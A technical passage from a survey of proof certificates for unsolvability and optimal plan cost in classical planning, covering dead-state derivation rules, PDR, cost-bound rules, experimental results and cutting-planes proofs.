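Plans can also be exponentially long. For example, a task that counts upwards in binary with n bits, one step per action, needs 2ⁿ − 1 actions to get from all zeros to all ones. In practice, though, plans are usually short. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, observe that certificates of unsolvability tend to be exponentially long unless their format is very carefully designed. They cite the certificates of Eriksson and colleagues as a design that can stay short for large classes of classical planning tasks.

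## Proofs built from rules about dead states

An inductive certificate has to describe one closed set of states, but planners usually conclude that a task is unsolvable in several steps. A planner might first remove facts and actions that no plan can use, then run a search that discards every state with an infinite estimate. In their 2020 tutorial, Eriksson and colleagues point out that later steps build on earlier ones, so the steps are hard to condense into a single argument. Techniques that need different representations, such as merge-and-shrink and h2, also cannot share one certificate.

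*A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) replaces the single set with a proof in which each line establishes one fact that later lines can use. Such a proof is easier to debug because a faulty proof fails at a particular line, whereas the fault in a rejected inductive certificate could be anywhere in a huge set.

### Dead states

A state is dead if no plan passes through it, either because no goal state is reachable from it or because it is not reachable from the initial state. In the solvable variant of the airlock, where the inner door starts open and the goal is out-open, the state {in-open, in-closed, out-closed} is dead because it is not reachable from the initial state, even though the action open-outer leads from it directly to a goal state.

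A set of states is dead if every state in it is dead. A task is unsolvable exactly when its initial state is dead, so deciding whether a state is dead is as hard as planning. Planners recognise only some dead states, and the proof records how they did so.

Every line of a proof except the last has the form "S is dead" or "S ⊆ S′". The sets can be the empty set ∅, the set {I} containing only the initial state, the set of all goal states (written Goals below), or sets that the planner defines by formulas or lists. A proof can take unions, intersections and complements of these sets. It can also use S[A], the set of all states reachable from S by one action, and [A]S, the set of all states from which one action can lead into S.

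Some lines are basic statements, which the checker tests on the actual sets. All others follow from earlier lines by a derivation rule.

### The derivation rules

These are the main rules, with the names from Eriksson's thesis:

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | none | ∅ is dead |
| Union | S is dead; S′ is dead | S ∪ S′ is dead |
| Subset | S ⊆ S′; S′ is dead | S is dead |
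| Progression goal | S[A] ⊆ S ∪ S′; S′ is dead; S ∩ Goals is dead | S is dead |
| Progression initial | S[A] ⊆ S ∪ S′; S′ is dead; {I} ⊆ S | the complement of S is dead |
| Regression goal | [A]S ⊆ S ∪ S′; S′ is dead; all goal states outside S are dead | the complement of S is dead |
| Regression initial | [A]S ⊆ S ∪ S′; S′ is dead; I is outside S | S is dead |
| Conclusion initial | {I} is dead | the task is unsolvable |
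| Conclusion goal | Goals is dead | the task is unsolvable |

The progression rules apply to a set S of states that actions can leave only by entering dead states. No plan passes through a dead state, so a plan that reaches S stays there until it ends in a goal state. The progression goal rule covers the case where every goal state in S is dead. No plan can then end in S, so all states in S are dead. If S instead contains the initial state, every plan starts in S and never leaves, so all states outside S are dead.

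The same reasoning works backwards in the regression rules. If actions can enter S only from dead states, any plan that passes through S must start in S. So if the initial state is outside S, no plan passes through S.

Eriksson and colleagues proved each rule once on paper, so the checker only has to confirm that the premises are already in the proof and that they match the rule symbol by symbol. Because it does not interpret the sets, it rejects a line that needs "S₄ ∩ S₆ is dead" if the proof has established only "S₆ ∩ S₄ is dead".

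The rules contain no information about any particular task, so a proof also needs basic statements. These are all inclusions between sets, and the proof system allows only forms that the checker can test in polynomial time. For example, the checker can test whether S[A] ⊆ S ∪ S′ one action at a time, as it does for inductive certificates. In most forms, all sets must have the same representation, but a plain inclusion S ⊆ S′ can mix two, which allows a proof to carry a result from one representation to another. Some combinations are still too hard, such as testing whether a set described by a Horn formula lies inside one described by a BDD. An explicit list of states works with every other representation, so a proof can use one as an intermediate step.

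### The airlock proof

Let Inv be the set of eight airlock states in which the doors are not both open and neither door is both open and closed. It is an inductive certificate, and any inductive certificate turns into a short proof:

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ is dead | empty set |
| 2 | Inv[A] ⊆ Inv ∪ ∅ | basic statement |
| 3 | Inv ∩ Goals ⊆ ∅ | basic statement |
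| 4 | Inv ∩ Goals is dead | subset, from 1 and 3 |
| 5 | Inv is dead | progression goal, from 1, 2 and 4 |
| 6 | {I} ⊆ Inv | basic statement |
| 7 | {I} is dead | subset, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | the task is unsolvable | conclusion initial, from 7 |

Lines 2, 3 and 6 are the three properties of an inductive certificate. Every unsolvable task has an inductive certificate, so every unsolvable task also has a proof.

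The rules also allow a proof in stages. Let N be the set of 12 states in which the doors are not both open. N is not inductive, because it includes states in which a door is both open and closed. Let C be the set of nine states in which neither door is both open and closed. A proof can deal with C first:

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ is dead | empty set |
| 2 | C[A] ⊆ C ∪ ∅ | basic statement |
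| 3 | {I} ⊆ C | basic statement |
| 4 | the complement of C is dead | progression initial, from 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | N[A] ⊆ N ∪ the complement of C | basic statement |
| 6 | N ∩ Goals ⊆ ∅ | basic statement |
| 7 | N ∩ Goals is dead | subset, from 1 and 6 |
| 8 | N is dead | progression goal, from 4, 5 and 7 |
| 9 | {I} ⊆ N | basic statement |
| 10 | {I} is dead | subset, from 8 and 9 |
| 11 | the task is unsolvable | conclusion initial, from 10 |

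Line 5 holds because open-inner can lead out of N only if the outer door is both open and closed, and the action leaves it that way. The same is true of open-outer and the inner door. N works unchanged because the proof has already ruled out the problematic states.

A preprocessing method by Vidal Alcázar and Álvaro Torralba, which many competition planners use, follows this pattern over several rounds. It looks for pairs of facts that cannot both hold in any state on a plan. Forward rounds apply the reasoning of h2 from the initial state and correspond to the progression initial rule. Backward rounds apply it from the goal and correspond to the regression goal rule. Each round ignores states that earlier rounds ruled out. For the airlock, the first forward round rules out the same three pairs as h2, one of which is the goal. All goal states are then dead, so the proof ends with the conclusion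 goal rule.

### Two heuristics in one proof

An example in Eriksson's thesis shows how two heuristics can contribute to the same proof. An A* search expands the initial state and three others, and discards two states, d₁ and d₂. Suppose that merge-and-shrink gave d₁ an infinite estimate and h2 did the same for d₂. Merge-and-shrink supplies an inductive set H₁ that contains d₁ and no goal state, represented as a BDD. H2 supplies a similar set H₂ for d₂, represented as a Horn formula. The proof has 25 lines and proceeds as follows:

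1. Basic statements establish that H₁ is inductive and contains no goal state, so H₁ is dead by the progression goal rule. This part uses only BDDs.
2. The same steps, using only Horn formulas, establish that H₂ is dead.
3. The checker confirms that {d₁} ⊆ H₁ and {d₂} ⊆ H₂. Here the left-hand side is an explicit list with one state, so the checker only has to look up that state in the BDD or formula.
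4. By the subset and union rules, {d₁} ∪ {d₂} is dead.
5. Let E be the set of expanded states. The checker confirms that E[A] ⊆ E ∪ {d₁} ∪ {d₂} and that E contains no goal state. E is therefore dead.
6. E contains the initial state, so the task is unsolvable.

From step 4 onwards, it no longer matters how the heuristics reached their conclusions. A search could use any number of heuristics, as long as each can prove that the states it discards are dead.

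### Size and checking time

The 2018 paper compares proofs with inductive certificates on 697 unsolvable tasks, with the same time and memory limits as the 2017 experiment.

| Planner | Solved | Proof produced | Proof verified | Inductive certificate produced | Inductive certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* with h-max | 211 | 168 | 167 | 135 | 125 |
| A* with merge-and-shrink | 230 | 191 | 184 | 200 | 163 |
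| A* with h2 | 183 | 177 | 177 | not tested | not tested |
| A* with merge-and-shrink and h2 | 204 | 199 | 195 | not possible | not possible |
| Clause learning | 385 | 386 | 383 | not tested | not tested |

The last row shows a planner by Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann. Its heuristic resembles h2, but uses a chosen collection of variable combinations instead of all pairs. The planner adds combinations as it learns from states it failed to rule out, and in this experiment it continued until the heuristic gave the initial state an infinite estimate. One Horn formula is then enough to prove the task unsolvable, however many states the planner visited, so producing the proof added almost no overhead.

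Proofs also have an advantage in ordinary A* searches. An inductive certificate for A* contains a separate set for every expanded state, so the checker in effect repeats the search one state at a time. A proof puts all the expanded states into one BDD and tests all their successors together, but it needs several lines for every discarded state. In her thesis, Eriksson found that proofs tend to be smaller than certificates when the search expanded most of the states it visited, and larger when it discarded most of them. The most extreme difference in the 2018 experiment was between a 60 KiB proof and a 19.2 GiB certificate for the same task.

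The thesis repeated the comparison with 3.5 GiB of memory, which narrowed the gap. The planner produced 172 proofs with h-max and 212 with merge-and-shrink, about as many as it produced certificates. The checker verified 156 and 198 of these proofs, 10 and 11 more than the number of verified certificates. The clearest difference was in checking time. Among tasks where both formats could be produced and verified, the proof was faster to check for 252 and the certificate for 80. Proofs were often ten times faster to check, and in extreme cases a thousand times. The certificate was faster to produce for 211 tasks and the proof for 165.

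Very large numbers of discarded states remained a problem. The checker ran out of memory on 14 merge-and-shrink proofs that each listed more than 3.5 million discarded states.

In the 2018 experiment, the checker initially rejected the clause-learning planner's proofs in two domains. Eriksson and colleagues found that the planner computed a stronger heuristic than the one described in its paper, because it also used pairs of facts that cannot both be true. After they added these pairs, the checker accepted the proofs, which confirmed that the planner's answers had been right.

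### The checker Helve

Helve is a C++ program that checks proofs in this system, and Eriksson and colleagues presented it in their 2020 tutorial. It reads a description of the task and a text file with the proof, along with separate files for any BDDs. In the format that Eriksson and colleagues describe, a line that starts with "e" defines a set of states, "a" defines a set of actions and "k" adds a statement. For example, the line

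`k 4 d 3 pg 1 0 3`

adds statement 4, which is that set 3 is dead. The justification is the progression goal rule ("pg"), applied to statements 1, 0 and 3. A proof with the same eight steps as the first airlock proof takes 16 lines, because the file must also define the sets. In 2020, Helve accepted only STRIPS tasks.

The checker in Eriksson's thesis reads its input from top to bottom and stores each statement that passes. If a statement fails, the checker prints an error and continues without storing it. At the end, it reports whether it derived that the task is unsolvable. The checker may contain bugs, and a later version in the proof assistant Lean addresses this risk.

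### Property directed reachability

By 2019, the proof system covered many kinds of search but no planner based on a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. A traditional SAT planner builds a formula that can be true if and only if a plan with n steps exists, and tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the task is unsolvable, the planner can stop only when n reaches an upper bound on the length of the shortest plan. The obvious bound is the number of states minus one, which is far too large to be useful.

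Property directed reachability (PDR) avoids this problem. Aaron Bradley introduced the method in 2011 for hardware model checking, and Martin Suda adapted it to planning in 2014. *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability* (Eriksson and Helmert, 2020) describes how it works and how it can produce proofs.

PDR maintains a sequence of sets of states called layers. Layer i contains every state from which a goal state is at most i steps away, and usually many other states. Layer 0 is the set of goal states. Each layer is represented by a CNF formula, and all layers except layer 0 start with no clauses, so they contain every state. In round n, the planner looks for a plan that starts at the initial state in layer n, continues to a state in layer n − 1, and so on down to a goal state in layer 0.

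If a state s in layer i has no successor in layer i − 1, it is blocked. The planner then looks for a reason, a small group of facts about s that would block any state that shares them. It excludes all such states by adding a clause to layer i and the layers below. At the end of each round, it also copies clauses from each layer to the next one up wherever they are valid there. When two neighbouring layers are identical, the task is unsolvable.

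For the airlock, layer 0 is in-open ∧ out-open, and the search ends after two further rounds:

- **Round 1.** The initial state has no successor in layer 0, because both "open" variables are false and one action can open only one door. The planner adds the clause in-open ∨ out-open to layer 1.
- **Round 2.** Opening the inner door leads to {in-open, out-closed}, which is in layer 1. This state is blocked because out-open is false and open-outer requires in-closed, which is also false. The planner adds in-closed ∨ out-open to layer 1. After trying the outer door, it likewise adds in-open ∨ out-closed. Layer 1 now contains no successor of the initial state, so the planner adds in-open ∨ out-open to layer 2. It then finds that the other two clauses are valid in layer 2 as well, and copies them. Layers 1 and 2 are now identical.

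The final layer contains the eight states in which both doors are open or some door is both open and closed. These states are the complement of Inv.

### Turning the final layer into a proof

Let L be the repeated layer. PDR guarantees that each layer contains all predecessors of the states in the layer below. When the two layers are identical, every predecessor of a state in L is also in L. L also contains all goal states but not the initial state. The regression initial rule, with ∅ as the dead set S′, then shows that L is dead. Goals is dead too by the subset rule, so the task is unsolvable.

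The checker has to confirm three basic statements: [A]L ⊆ L, Goals ⊆ L, and that the initial state is outside L. This is easy for STRIPS tasks. Making more variables true in a STRIPS state never makes an action inapplicable or a goal unsatisfied, so the reason for a blocked state only needs to include variables that are false. The resulting clauses contain no negated variables, as in the airlock example. They are a special case of dual-Horn formulas, which allow at most one negated variable per clause and are as easy to check as Horn formulas.

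When preconditions and goals can also require variables to be false, the clauses can take any form. Deciding whether one arbitrary CNF formula implies another is coNP-complete, so no polynomial method exists unless P = NP. Eriksson and Helmert therefore include evidence from the SAT solver in the proof. Almost all SAT solvers can output a certificate when they find that a formula is contradictory, and separate programs can check these certificates in time polynomial in their size.

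To confirm that [A]L ⊆ L, the checker considers each clause γ of L separately. Let Λ be the formula for L, Λ′ its primed version, which describes the later state, and τ(A) a transition formula that covers all actions. Every predecessor of a state in L satisfies γ exactly if

Λ′ ∧ τ(A) ∧ ¬γ

is contradictory. PDR has already had the SAT solver refute such a formula when it added γ to a layer. The layer below may have gained clauses since then, but a contradictory formula remains contradictory when it gains clauses. The planner can therefore reuse the old certificates and does not have to solve anything again.

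Suda also described a variant of PDR that does not use a SAT solver. On tasks with negative preconditions, it cannot copy clauses between layers efficiently, so it skips that step and detects fewer unsolvable tasks. When it does detect that a task is unsolvable, the negations of the final clauses form a 1-disjunctive certificate, which the proof system can also express.

Eriksson and Helmert tested the method on 704 unsolvable STRIPS tasks, with 30 minutes for the planner, 2 hours for the checker and 2 GiB of memory for each. They compared it with three planners from the earlier experiments:

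| Planner | Solved | Proof produced | Proof verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDR | 388 | 384 | 382 |
| Clause learning | 394 | 386 | 385 |
| A* with merge-and-shrink | 224 | 197 | 178 |
| A* with h-max | 203 | 156 | 140 |

PDR lost only four tasks because it had to produce proofs, and two more because the checker ran out of time. Its proofs averaged less than 0.5 MiB, while A* proofs were up to five orders of magnitude larger. PDR and clause learning both end with a short reason for unsolvability and do not have to document their search state by state. However, the experiment used Suda's program without a SAT solver, so it did not measure the overhead of proofs that include SAT certificates.

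### Techniques without certificates

Several planning techniques still had no certificates in 2020. For traditional SAT planners, a proof would have to show that the upper bound on plan length is correct, that no plan exists within the bound, and that these two facts together imply the task is unsolvable.

Partial-order reduction, symmetry reduction and dominance pruning are harder to cover. Eriksson illustrates partial-order reduction with n light switches that all have to be turned on. The order makes no difference, so a planner can fix one order and avoid exploring 2ⁿ combinations. It may then skip a state that lies on a plan, because another plan avoids that state. The derivation rules can establish that no plan passes through a state, but not that every plan through it can be replaced by one that avoids it. Eriksson and Helmert regard a uniform way to check such reasoning as a major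 step towards covering the full range of planners.

Other techniques rely on sets of states that can be hard to represent in a proof. Dead-end potentials assign each state a number that no action can increase, and prove a task unsolvable if the initial state has a lower number than every goal state. The states with at most the initial state's number form an inductive set, but Eriksson left open how to express it as a formula that a checker can handle. Merge-and-shrink has a similar problem when it merges variables in a branching order rather than one at a time, because its BDD can become too large.

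The 2023 master's thesis *Certifying Unsolvability using CNF Formulas* returns to inductive certificates and studies how planners can produce them as CNF formulas and how checkers can validate them.

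## Two ways to prove that no cheaper plan exists

A plan of cost B is optimal if B is a lower bound, meaning that no plan costs less than B. Validators already check the plan, so an optimality certificate only has to prove the lower bound. Unsolvability is the extreme case, because every number is a lower bound for a task that has no plan.

Planning researchers more commonly ask whether a plan of cost at most B exists. In *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*, Helmert and Schindler (2026) prefer to ask whether a plan of cost strictly below B exists, since such a plan would beat the plan of cost B already found. With whole-number costs, "below B" means the same as "at most B − 1", but the strict version also works when costs can be fractions.

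Mugdan and colleagues developed the first general certificates for lower bounds on plan cost. Their first method builds the bound into the planning task and certifies that the new task is unsolvable. Their second method replaces the rules about dead states with rules about the cost of reaching the goal.

### Compiling the bound into the task

The compilation adds a counter that records how much a sequence of actions has cost so far, and removes every action that would bring the total to B or more. For a task with variables V, actions A, initial state I and goal G, the compiled task has

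- the variables in V, and a new variable cᵢ for every whole number i from 0 to B − 1;
- for every action a in A and every i for which j = i + cost(a) is below B, a copy of a that also requires cᵢ, deletes cᵢ and adds cⱼ;
- the initial state I ∪ {c₀};
- the unchanged goal G.

The compiled task is unsolvable exactly when every plan for the original task costs at least B. Replacing each action with the copy that matches the cost so far turns any original plan that costs less than B into a plan for the compiled task. Conversely, removing the counter from a plan for the compiled task leaves a plan for the original task, and this plan costs less than B because the counter has no values of B or higher.

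In the solvable variant of the airlock, the inner door starts open, the goal is out-open, and the plan close-inner, open-outer costs 2. With B = 2, the counter variables are c₀ and c₁, and each action has a single copy, which replaces c₀ with c₁. In the initial state {in-open, out-closed, c₀}, only close-inner is applicable. It leads to {in-closed, out-closed, c₁}, where no action is applicable because every copy requires c₀. These two states form an inductive certificate for the compiled task, so no plan for the original task costs less than 2.

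The compiled task grows with the value of B. If every airlock action cost 1,000 instead of 1, B would be 2,000, and the compiled task would have 2,000 counter variables and 4,000 actions. Dold and colleagues therefore call the growth exponential in the size of the task, since adding a few digits to the action costs can make B thousands of times larger. Helmert and Schindler keep the counter small by storing it in binary, which takes 11 bits for B = 2,000. They translate planning tasks into hardware circuits, which can contain gates that do the addition, whereas a STRIPS action has fixed effects.

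### The lights example

Even a small compiled task can be much harder to search than the original. Mugdan and colleagues show this with a task in which n lights must all be turned on, each by its own switch. They solve it using A* with LM-cut, an admissible heuristic based on the delete relaxation. LM-cut always gives the exact remaining cost here, so A* finds an optimal plan after n expansions.

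The compiled task with B = n has 2ⁿ − 1 reachable states, one for every combination of lights except the one in which all are on. None of them leads to the goal, because the counter runs out before the last light is on. LM-cut detects this only in the n states where a single light is still off and no action is applicable. It fails in all other states because the relaxed task never deletes the current counter value, so each remaining switch can be used as if the others had not reduced the budget.

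A* therefore has to expand the other 2ⁿ − 1 − n states. For n = 20, that is 1,048,555 expansions to prove that a plan found in 20 expansions is optimal. A short certificate exists. It consists of the states in which exactly one counter variable is true and the number of lit lights is at most the number that variable represents. A small BDD can represent this set, but A* with LM-cut can find it only by going through the states one at a time.

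### An unchecked step

The checker verifies that the compiled task is unsolvable, but not that it matches the original. Suppose a planner for the airlock variant returns the wasteful plan close-inner, open-inner, close-inner, open-outer and reports its cost of 4 as optimal. A correct compilation with B = 4 is solvable, so it has no valid certificate of unsolvability. But if a bug leaves c₀ out of the initial state, no action is applicable and the compiled task is unsolvable. The checker would then accept a certificate for it, and the wasteful plan would pass as optimal.

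*Benchmarks, Code and Data from Mugdan et al, ICAPS 2023* uses two scripts for this step. One reads the optimal cost from the results of an earlier run, and the other writes the compiled task. The second script is simple, but a certificate does not protect against a mistake in it.

Mugdan and colleagues also object that the compilation does not follow the spirit of certifying algorithms. The certificate comes from a second search on a different task, often by a different algorithm, and does not show why the original planner reported its plan as optimal.

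### Rules for cost bounds

The second method keeps the basic statements and derivation rules of the proof system for unsolvability, but replaces statements of the form "S is dead" with gc(S) ≥ x, where gc stands for "goal cost". The new statement means that every path from a state in S to a goal state costs at least x.

In the rules below, Aᵢ is the set of actions that cost exactly i, and S[Aᵢ] is the set of states reachable from S in one step using these actions.

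| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial bound | none | gc(S) ≥ 0 |
| Empty set | none | gc(∅) ≥ ∞ |
| Subset | S ⊆ S′; gc(S′) ≥ x | gc(S) ≥ x |
| Union | gc(S) ≥ x; gc(S′) ≥ x′ | gc(S ∪ S′) ≥ min(x, x′) |
| Progression | S ∩ Goals ⊆ ∅; for every action cost i, S[Aᵢ] ⊆ S ∪ Sᵢ and gc(Sᵢ) ≥ xᵢ | gc(S) ≥ the minimum of xᵢ + i over all i |
| Initial state | gc({I}) ≥ x | every plan costs at least x |

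The trivial bound holds because no action has a negative cost. Any bound holds for the empty set because it contains no states. A bound for a set also holds for all its subsets, and the weaker of two sets' bounds holds for their union.

The progression rule does most of the work. Mugdan and colleagues introduce it with a state s that is not a goal state and has two successors. An action of cost 6 leads to s₁, from which the goal costs at least 2, and an action of cost 4 leads to s₂, from which it costs at least 5. Any plan from s has to go through one of them, so it costs at least

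min(6 + 2, 4 + 5) = 8.

The rule applies this reasoning to a whole set S. Since S contains no goal state, every plan from S must leave it. If the action that leaves S costs i, it leads to a state in Sᵢ, and the rest of the plan costs at least xᵢ. Actions may also lead from one state in S to another, so when all actions cost 1, a single application of the rule proves that the goal cost of every non-goal state is at least 1. If some actions are free, a planner can choose S to keep free actions within it. S₀ is then the empty set, whose infinite bound does not affect the minimum.

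The rule can also prove that a task is unsolvable. If S is an inductive set without goal states, every Sᵢ can be the empty set, and the rule gives gc(S) ≥ ∞. Applying the rule to the eight-state invariant of the original airlock task proves that no plan opens both doors.

In the solvable variant, where the goal is out-open, let S₁ be the set of states in which out-open is false, and S₂ the set of states in which out-open and in-closed are both false. All actions cost 1, so the progression rule only has to consider A₁, which is the set A of all actions:

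| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gc(all states) ≥ 0 | trivial bound |
| 2 | S₁ ∩ Goals ⊆ ∅ | basic statement |
| 3 | S₁[A] ⊆ S₁ ∪ all states | basic statement |
| 4 | gc(S₁) ≥ 0 + 1 = 1 | progression, from 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | S₂ ∩ Goals ⊆ ∅ | basic statement |
| 6 | S₂[A] ⊆ S₂ ∪ S₁ | basic statement |
| 7 | gc(S₂) ≥ 1 + 1 = 2 | progression, from 4, 5 and 6 |
| 8 | {I} ⊆ S₂ | basic statement |
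| 9 | gc({I}) ≥ 2 | subset, from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | every plan costs at least 2 | initial state, from 9 |

Line 6 holds because open-outer, the only action that adds out-open, requires in-closed, which is false in S₂.

### Building the proof from a search

The airlock proof follows a pattern that works for any task. A planner needs a family of sets S₁, S₂ and so on up to the bound B, with three properties:

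- no set in the family contains a goal state;
- an action of cost j, with j below i, leads from a state in Sᵢ to a state in Sᵢ₋ⱼ;
- the last set, for i = B, contains the initial state.

The progression rule then proves gc(Sᵢ) ≥ i for each i in turn. For actions that cost i or more, their own cost is enough. If Sᵢ contains all states with a goal cost of at least i, the family has all three properties whenever B is the optimal cost. Every optimal plan therefore has a proof, but building this one would require knowing the goal cost of every state. A planner has to construct its family from information gathered during the search.

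Blind search, which uses no heuristic, expands states in order of g(s), the lowest known cost of reaching s. When it reaches a goal state at cost B, it has expanded every state with g(s) below B. Reaching the goal from any such state must cost at least B − g(s), or the search would have found a cheaper plan. The planner can therefore define Sᵢ as the set of states it has seen with B − g(s) ≥ i. In the airlock variant, S₂ contains only the initial state, and S₁ also contains the state with both doors closed. The planner can store each set as a BDD while it searches. The number of lines in the proof grows with B times the highest action cost.

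A* can leave a state s that it has reached unexpanded if g(s) + h(s) is at least B. The proof needs a lower bound of B − g(s) for this state, and h(s) is at least that large. The heuristic must then supply a proof that gc({s}) ≥ h(s). The planner combines these states with the union rule and uses the progression rule for the states it expanded.

Mugdan and colleagues developed such a subproof for h-max. To certify the estimate for a state s, the planner uses the cost that h-max computed for each variable. It defines Sᵢ as the set of states in which every true variable has a cost of at most h-max(s) − i. In the airlock variant, the initial state gives in-open and out-closed a cost of 0, in-closed a cost of 1 and out-open a cost of 2. The resulting sets are the S₁ and S₂ in the table above, so h-max alone proves the plan optimal. Each set only requires certain variables to be false, which keeps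 its BDD small, but the planner must write a separate subproof for every state that A* left unexpanded.

The lights example shows how much the heuristic matters. The rules give a short proof that an optimal plan for n lights has cost n, using the sets Sᵢ of states in which at least i lights are off. But h-max estimates 1 for every state with a light off, so for 20 lights A* with h-max would expand more than a million states even in the original task. LM-cut avoids this, but Mugdan and colleagues did not construct subproofs for it.

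Pattern databases are another problem. Dold and colleagues observe that the method suits heuristics that work forwards from the evaluated state, as h-max does, whereas a planner fills a pattern database backwards from the goal. They find it unclear how to certify the stored distances without exploring the simplified task again for every evaluated state. The rules do not seem to require this repetition. The states with a stored distance of at least i include no goal state, and an action of cost j lowers the distance by at most j, so one family of sets could serve all evaluated states. But Mugdan and colleagues did not build or test such a proof, and their experiment covers only blind search and h-max.

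### The 2023 experiment

Mugdan and colleagues tested both methods in the planner Fast Downward on STRIPS tasks from the planning competitions. In 1,190 tasks every action costs 1, and the other 637 have different action costs. Each planner run was limited to 30 minutes and 3.5 GiB of memory. Helve, extended with the new rules, checked the certificates, with a limit of four hours for each.

For the compilation, A* with LM-cut first found an optimal plan. A second run searched the compiled task with h-max or merge-and-shrink and produced an unsolvability certificate. The translation script supports only tasks in which every action costs 1. With the rules for cost bounds, a single run had to both find the plan and write the proof, so this method had tighter limits.

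| Tasks | Method | Solved | Certified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,190 with unit costs | Compilation, h-max | 549 | 292 | 278 |
| 1,190 with unit costs | Compilation, merge-and-shrink | 549 | 339 | 316 |
| 1,190 with unit costs | Cost bounds, blind search | 413 | 372 | 364 |
| 1,190 with unit costs | Cost bounds, h-max | 448 | 380 | 324 |
| 637 with other costs | Cost bounds, blind search | 287 | 248 | 243 |
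| 637 with other costs | Cost bounds, h-max | 345 | 272 | 234 |

"Solved" counts the tasks for which the planner found an optimal plan without producing certificates. For the compilation, this count comes from the first search, which used LM-cut, a stronger heuristic than h-max that solved more tasks. The compilation then failed to certify 38% to 47% of these tasks, mostly because the second search ran out of time. Merge-and-shrink did better than h-max because it recognises more of the dead states in the compiled task.

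Across both groups of tasks, blind search solved 700 tasks. The rules for cost bounds produced certificates for 620 of them, and Helve verified 607. Search with h-max solved 793 tasks, of which 652 got certificates and 558 were verified. Blind search thus had more verified bounds despite solving fewer tasks. Its proofs need no subproofs from a heuristic, while the h-max certificates tended to be the largest in the experiment.

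Writing proofs with the rules for cost bounds made the planner about ten times slower on average. The compilation with h-max was often at least 100 times slower than the original search. With merge-and-shrink, the slowdown was sometimes as large but usually smaller, and in rare cases the search of the compiled task was faster than the original search.

Helve accepted all 1,759 certificates that it finished checking. Mugdan and colleagues write in their abstract that all certificates were verified, but Helve ran out of time or memory on another 144. The experiment found no error in the planner's claims of optimality, but it could not check those for the hardest tasks.

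A planner does not need to write a certificate for every run if it comes with a proof that the plans it returns are optimal. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a heuristic for each planning domain, together with a proof that the heuristic is admissible. The proof assistant Lean checks this proof once, along with general proofs about grounding and search. Together, the proofs cover every task in the domain that satisfies certain stated assumptions. The planner solved 281 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner without such proofs. The guarantee does not cover reports that a task is unsolvable.

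### Combining heuristics

Mugdan and colleagues concluded that the rules for cost bounds are the better choice where a planner can use them. The compilation remains a fallback for other planners, since it needs only the cost of the plan and works no matter how the planner found that plan. The researchers expect the rules to cover many more algorithms, because new rules can be added as needed.

The proof for A* requires each heuristic's bound to be stated in terms of a BDD, even if another representation suits the heuristic better. The proof system for unsolvability can already transfer results from one representation to another, and Mugdan and colleagues expect the same methods to work for cost bounds.

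Combining the estimates of several heuristics is harder. If a planner uses the highest of several estimates, the proof can use the heuristic that gave the highest value for each state. But the strongest optimal planners often add estimates, which is safe only if no cost is counted twice. Suppose one master switch turns on two lights at a cost of 2. A heuristic that considers only the first light gives an estimate of 2, and so does one that considers only the second. Their sum is 4, although the true cost is 2.

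Cost partitioning solves this by dividing each action's cost among the heuristics. If each heuristic counts the master switch as costing 1, the estimates add up to 2, which is correct. Mugdan and colleagues cannot express this argument with their rules, because every bound in a proof refers to the full action costs and no rule adds the bounds from two heuristics. They left cost partitioning as an open problem. Dold and colleagues, whose 2025 certificates use linear inequalities instead of these rules, call it perhaps the most important technique in optimal planning. They believe their inequalities can handle it but have not yet shown how.

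## Certificates written as pseudo-Boolean inequalities

The rules for cost bounds cannot add one heuristic's estimate to another's. In the certificates of Dold and colleagues, every statement is a linear inequality over variables that are 0 or 1. A single inequality can refer to both the facts true in a state and the cost of reaching it, and a proof can add inequalities together. Researchers had already used VeriPB, a checker for such proofs, in areas such as constraint programming and integer programming. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes the checker and its formally verified backend.

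### Cutting planes

A pseudo-Boolean constraint requires a weighted sum of literals to reach a given number. For example,

2x + y + ¬z ≥ 2

holds if x is 1, and also if y is 1 and z is 0. The literal ¬z has the value 1 − z. All weights are non-negative whole numbers. This is no restriction, because a program can replace −z with ¬z − 1. Clauses are a special case: "x or y or ¬z" becomes x + y + ¬z ≥ 1. The implication "if x and y, then z" is the clause ¬x + ¬y + z ≥ 1, for which (x ∧ y) → z is a shorthand.

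Cutting planes is a proof system that derives new constraints from given ones. It may use the fact that every literal is at least 0, and it has three rules:

- Linear combination multiplies two constraints by non-negative whole numbers and adds them. From x + y ≥ 1, x + z ≥ 1 and y + z ≥ 1, two additions give 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3.
- Division divides every number in a constraint by the same positive whole number and rounds up. Dividing 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3 by 2 gives x + y + z ≥ 2. Rounding 1.5 up to 2 is safe because x + y + z is always a whole number.
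- Saturation reduces any weight that is larger than the right-hand side to the right-hand side. It turns 5x + 2y ≥ 3 into 3x + 2y ≥ 3. Setting x to 1 satisfies both versions.

Writing out every such step would make proofs very long, so VeriPB also accepts a constraint in a single step if it follows by reverse unit propagation (RUP). The checker assumes that the constraint is false and looks for variables that can now take only one value. In 3x + y + z ≥ 3, for instance, x has to be 1, because y and z together contribute at most 2. Each such value may determine others. If some variable would have to be both 0 and 1, the assumption was wrong, so the constraint holds.

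Given x + y ≥ 1 and x + ¬y ≥ 1, RUP can derive x ≥ 1. If x were 0, one constraint would require y to be 1 and the other would require it to be 0. But RUP cannot derive x + y + z ≥ 2 from the three constraints in the list above. If x + y + z ≥ 2 is false, at most one of the variables is 1, but no single constraint forces the value of any variable. In such cases the proof must state the additions and the division explicitly.

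Reification introduces a new variable r that is 1 exactly when a given constraint holds. For x + y + z ≥ 2, two inequalities define r:

2¬r + x + y + z ≥ 2

2r + ¬x + ¬y + ¬z ≥ 2

If r is 1, the upper inequality becomes x + y + z ≥ 2. If r is 0, the lower one requires at least two of the three variables to be 0, so x + y + z ≥ 2 is false. Later constraints can use r like any other variable.

### Encoding the planning task

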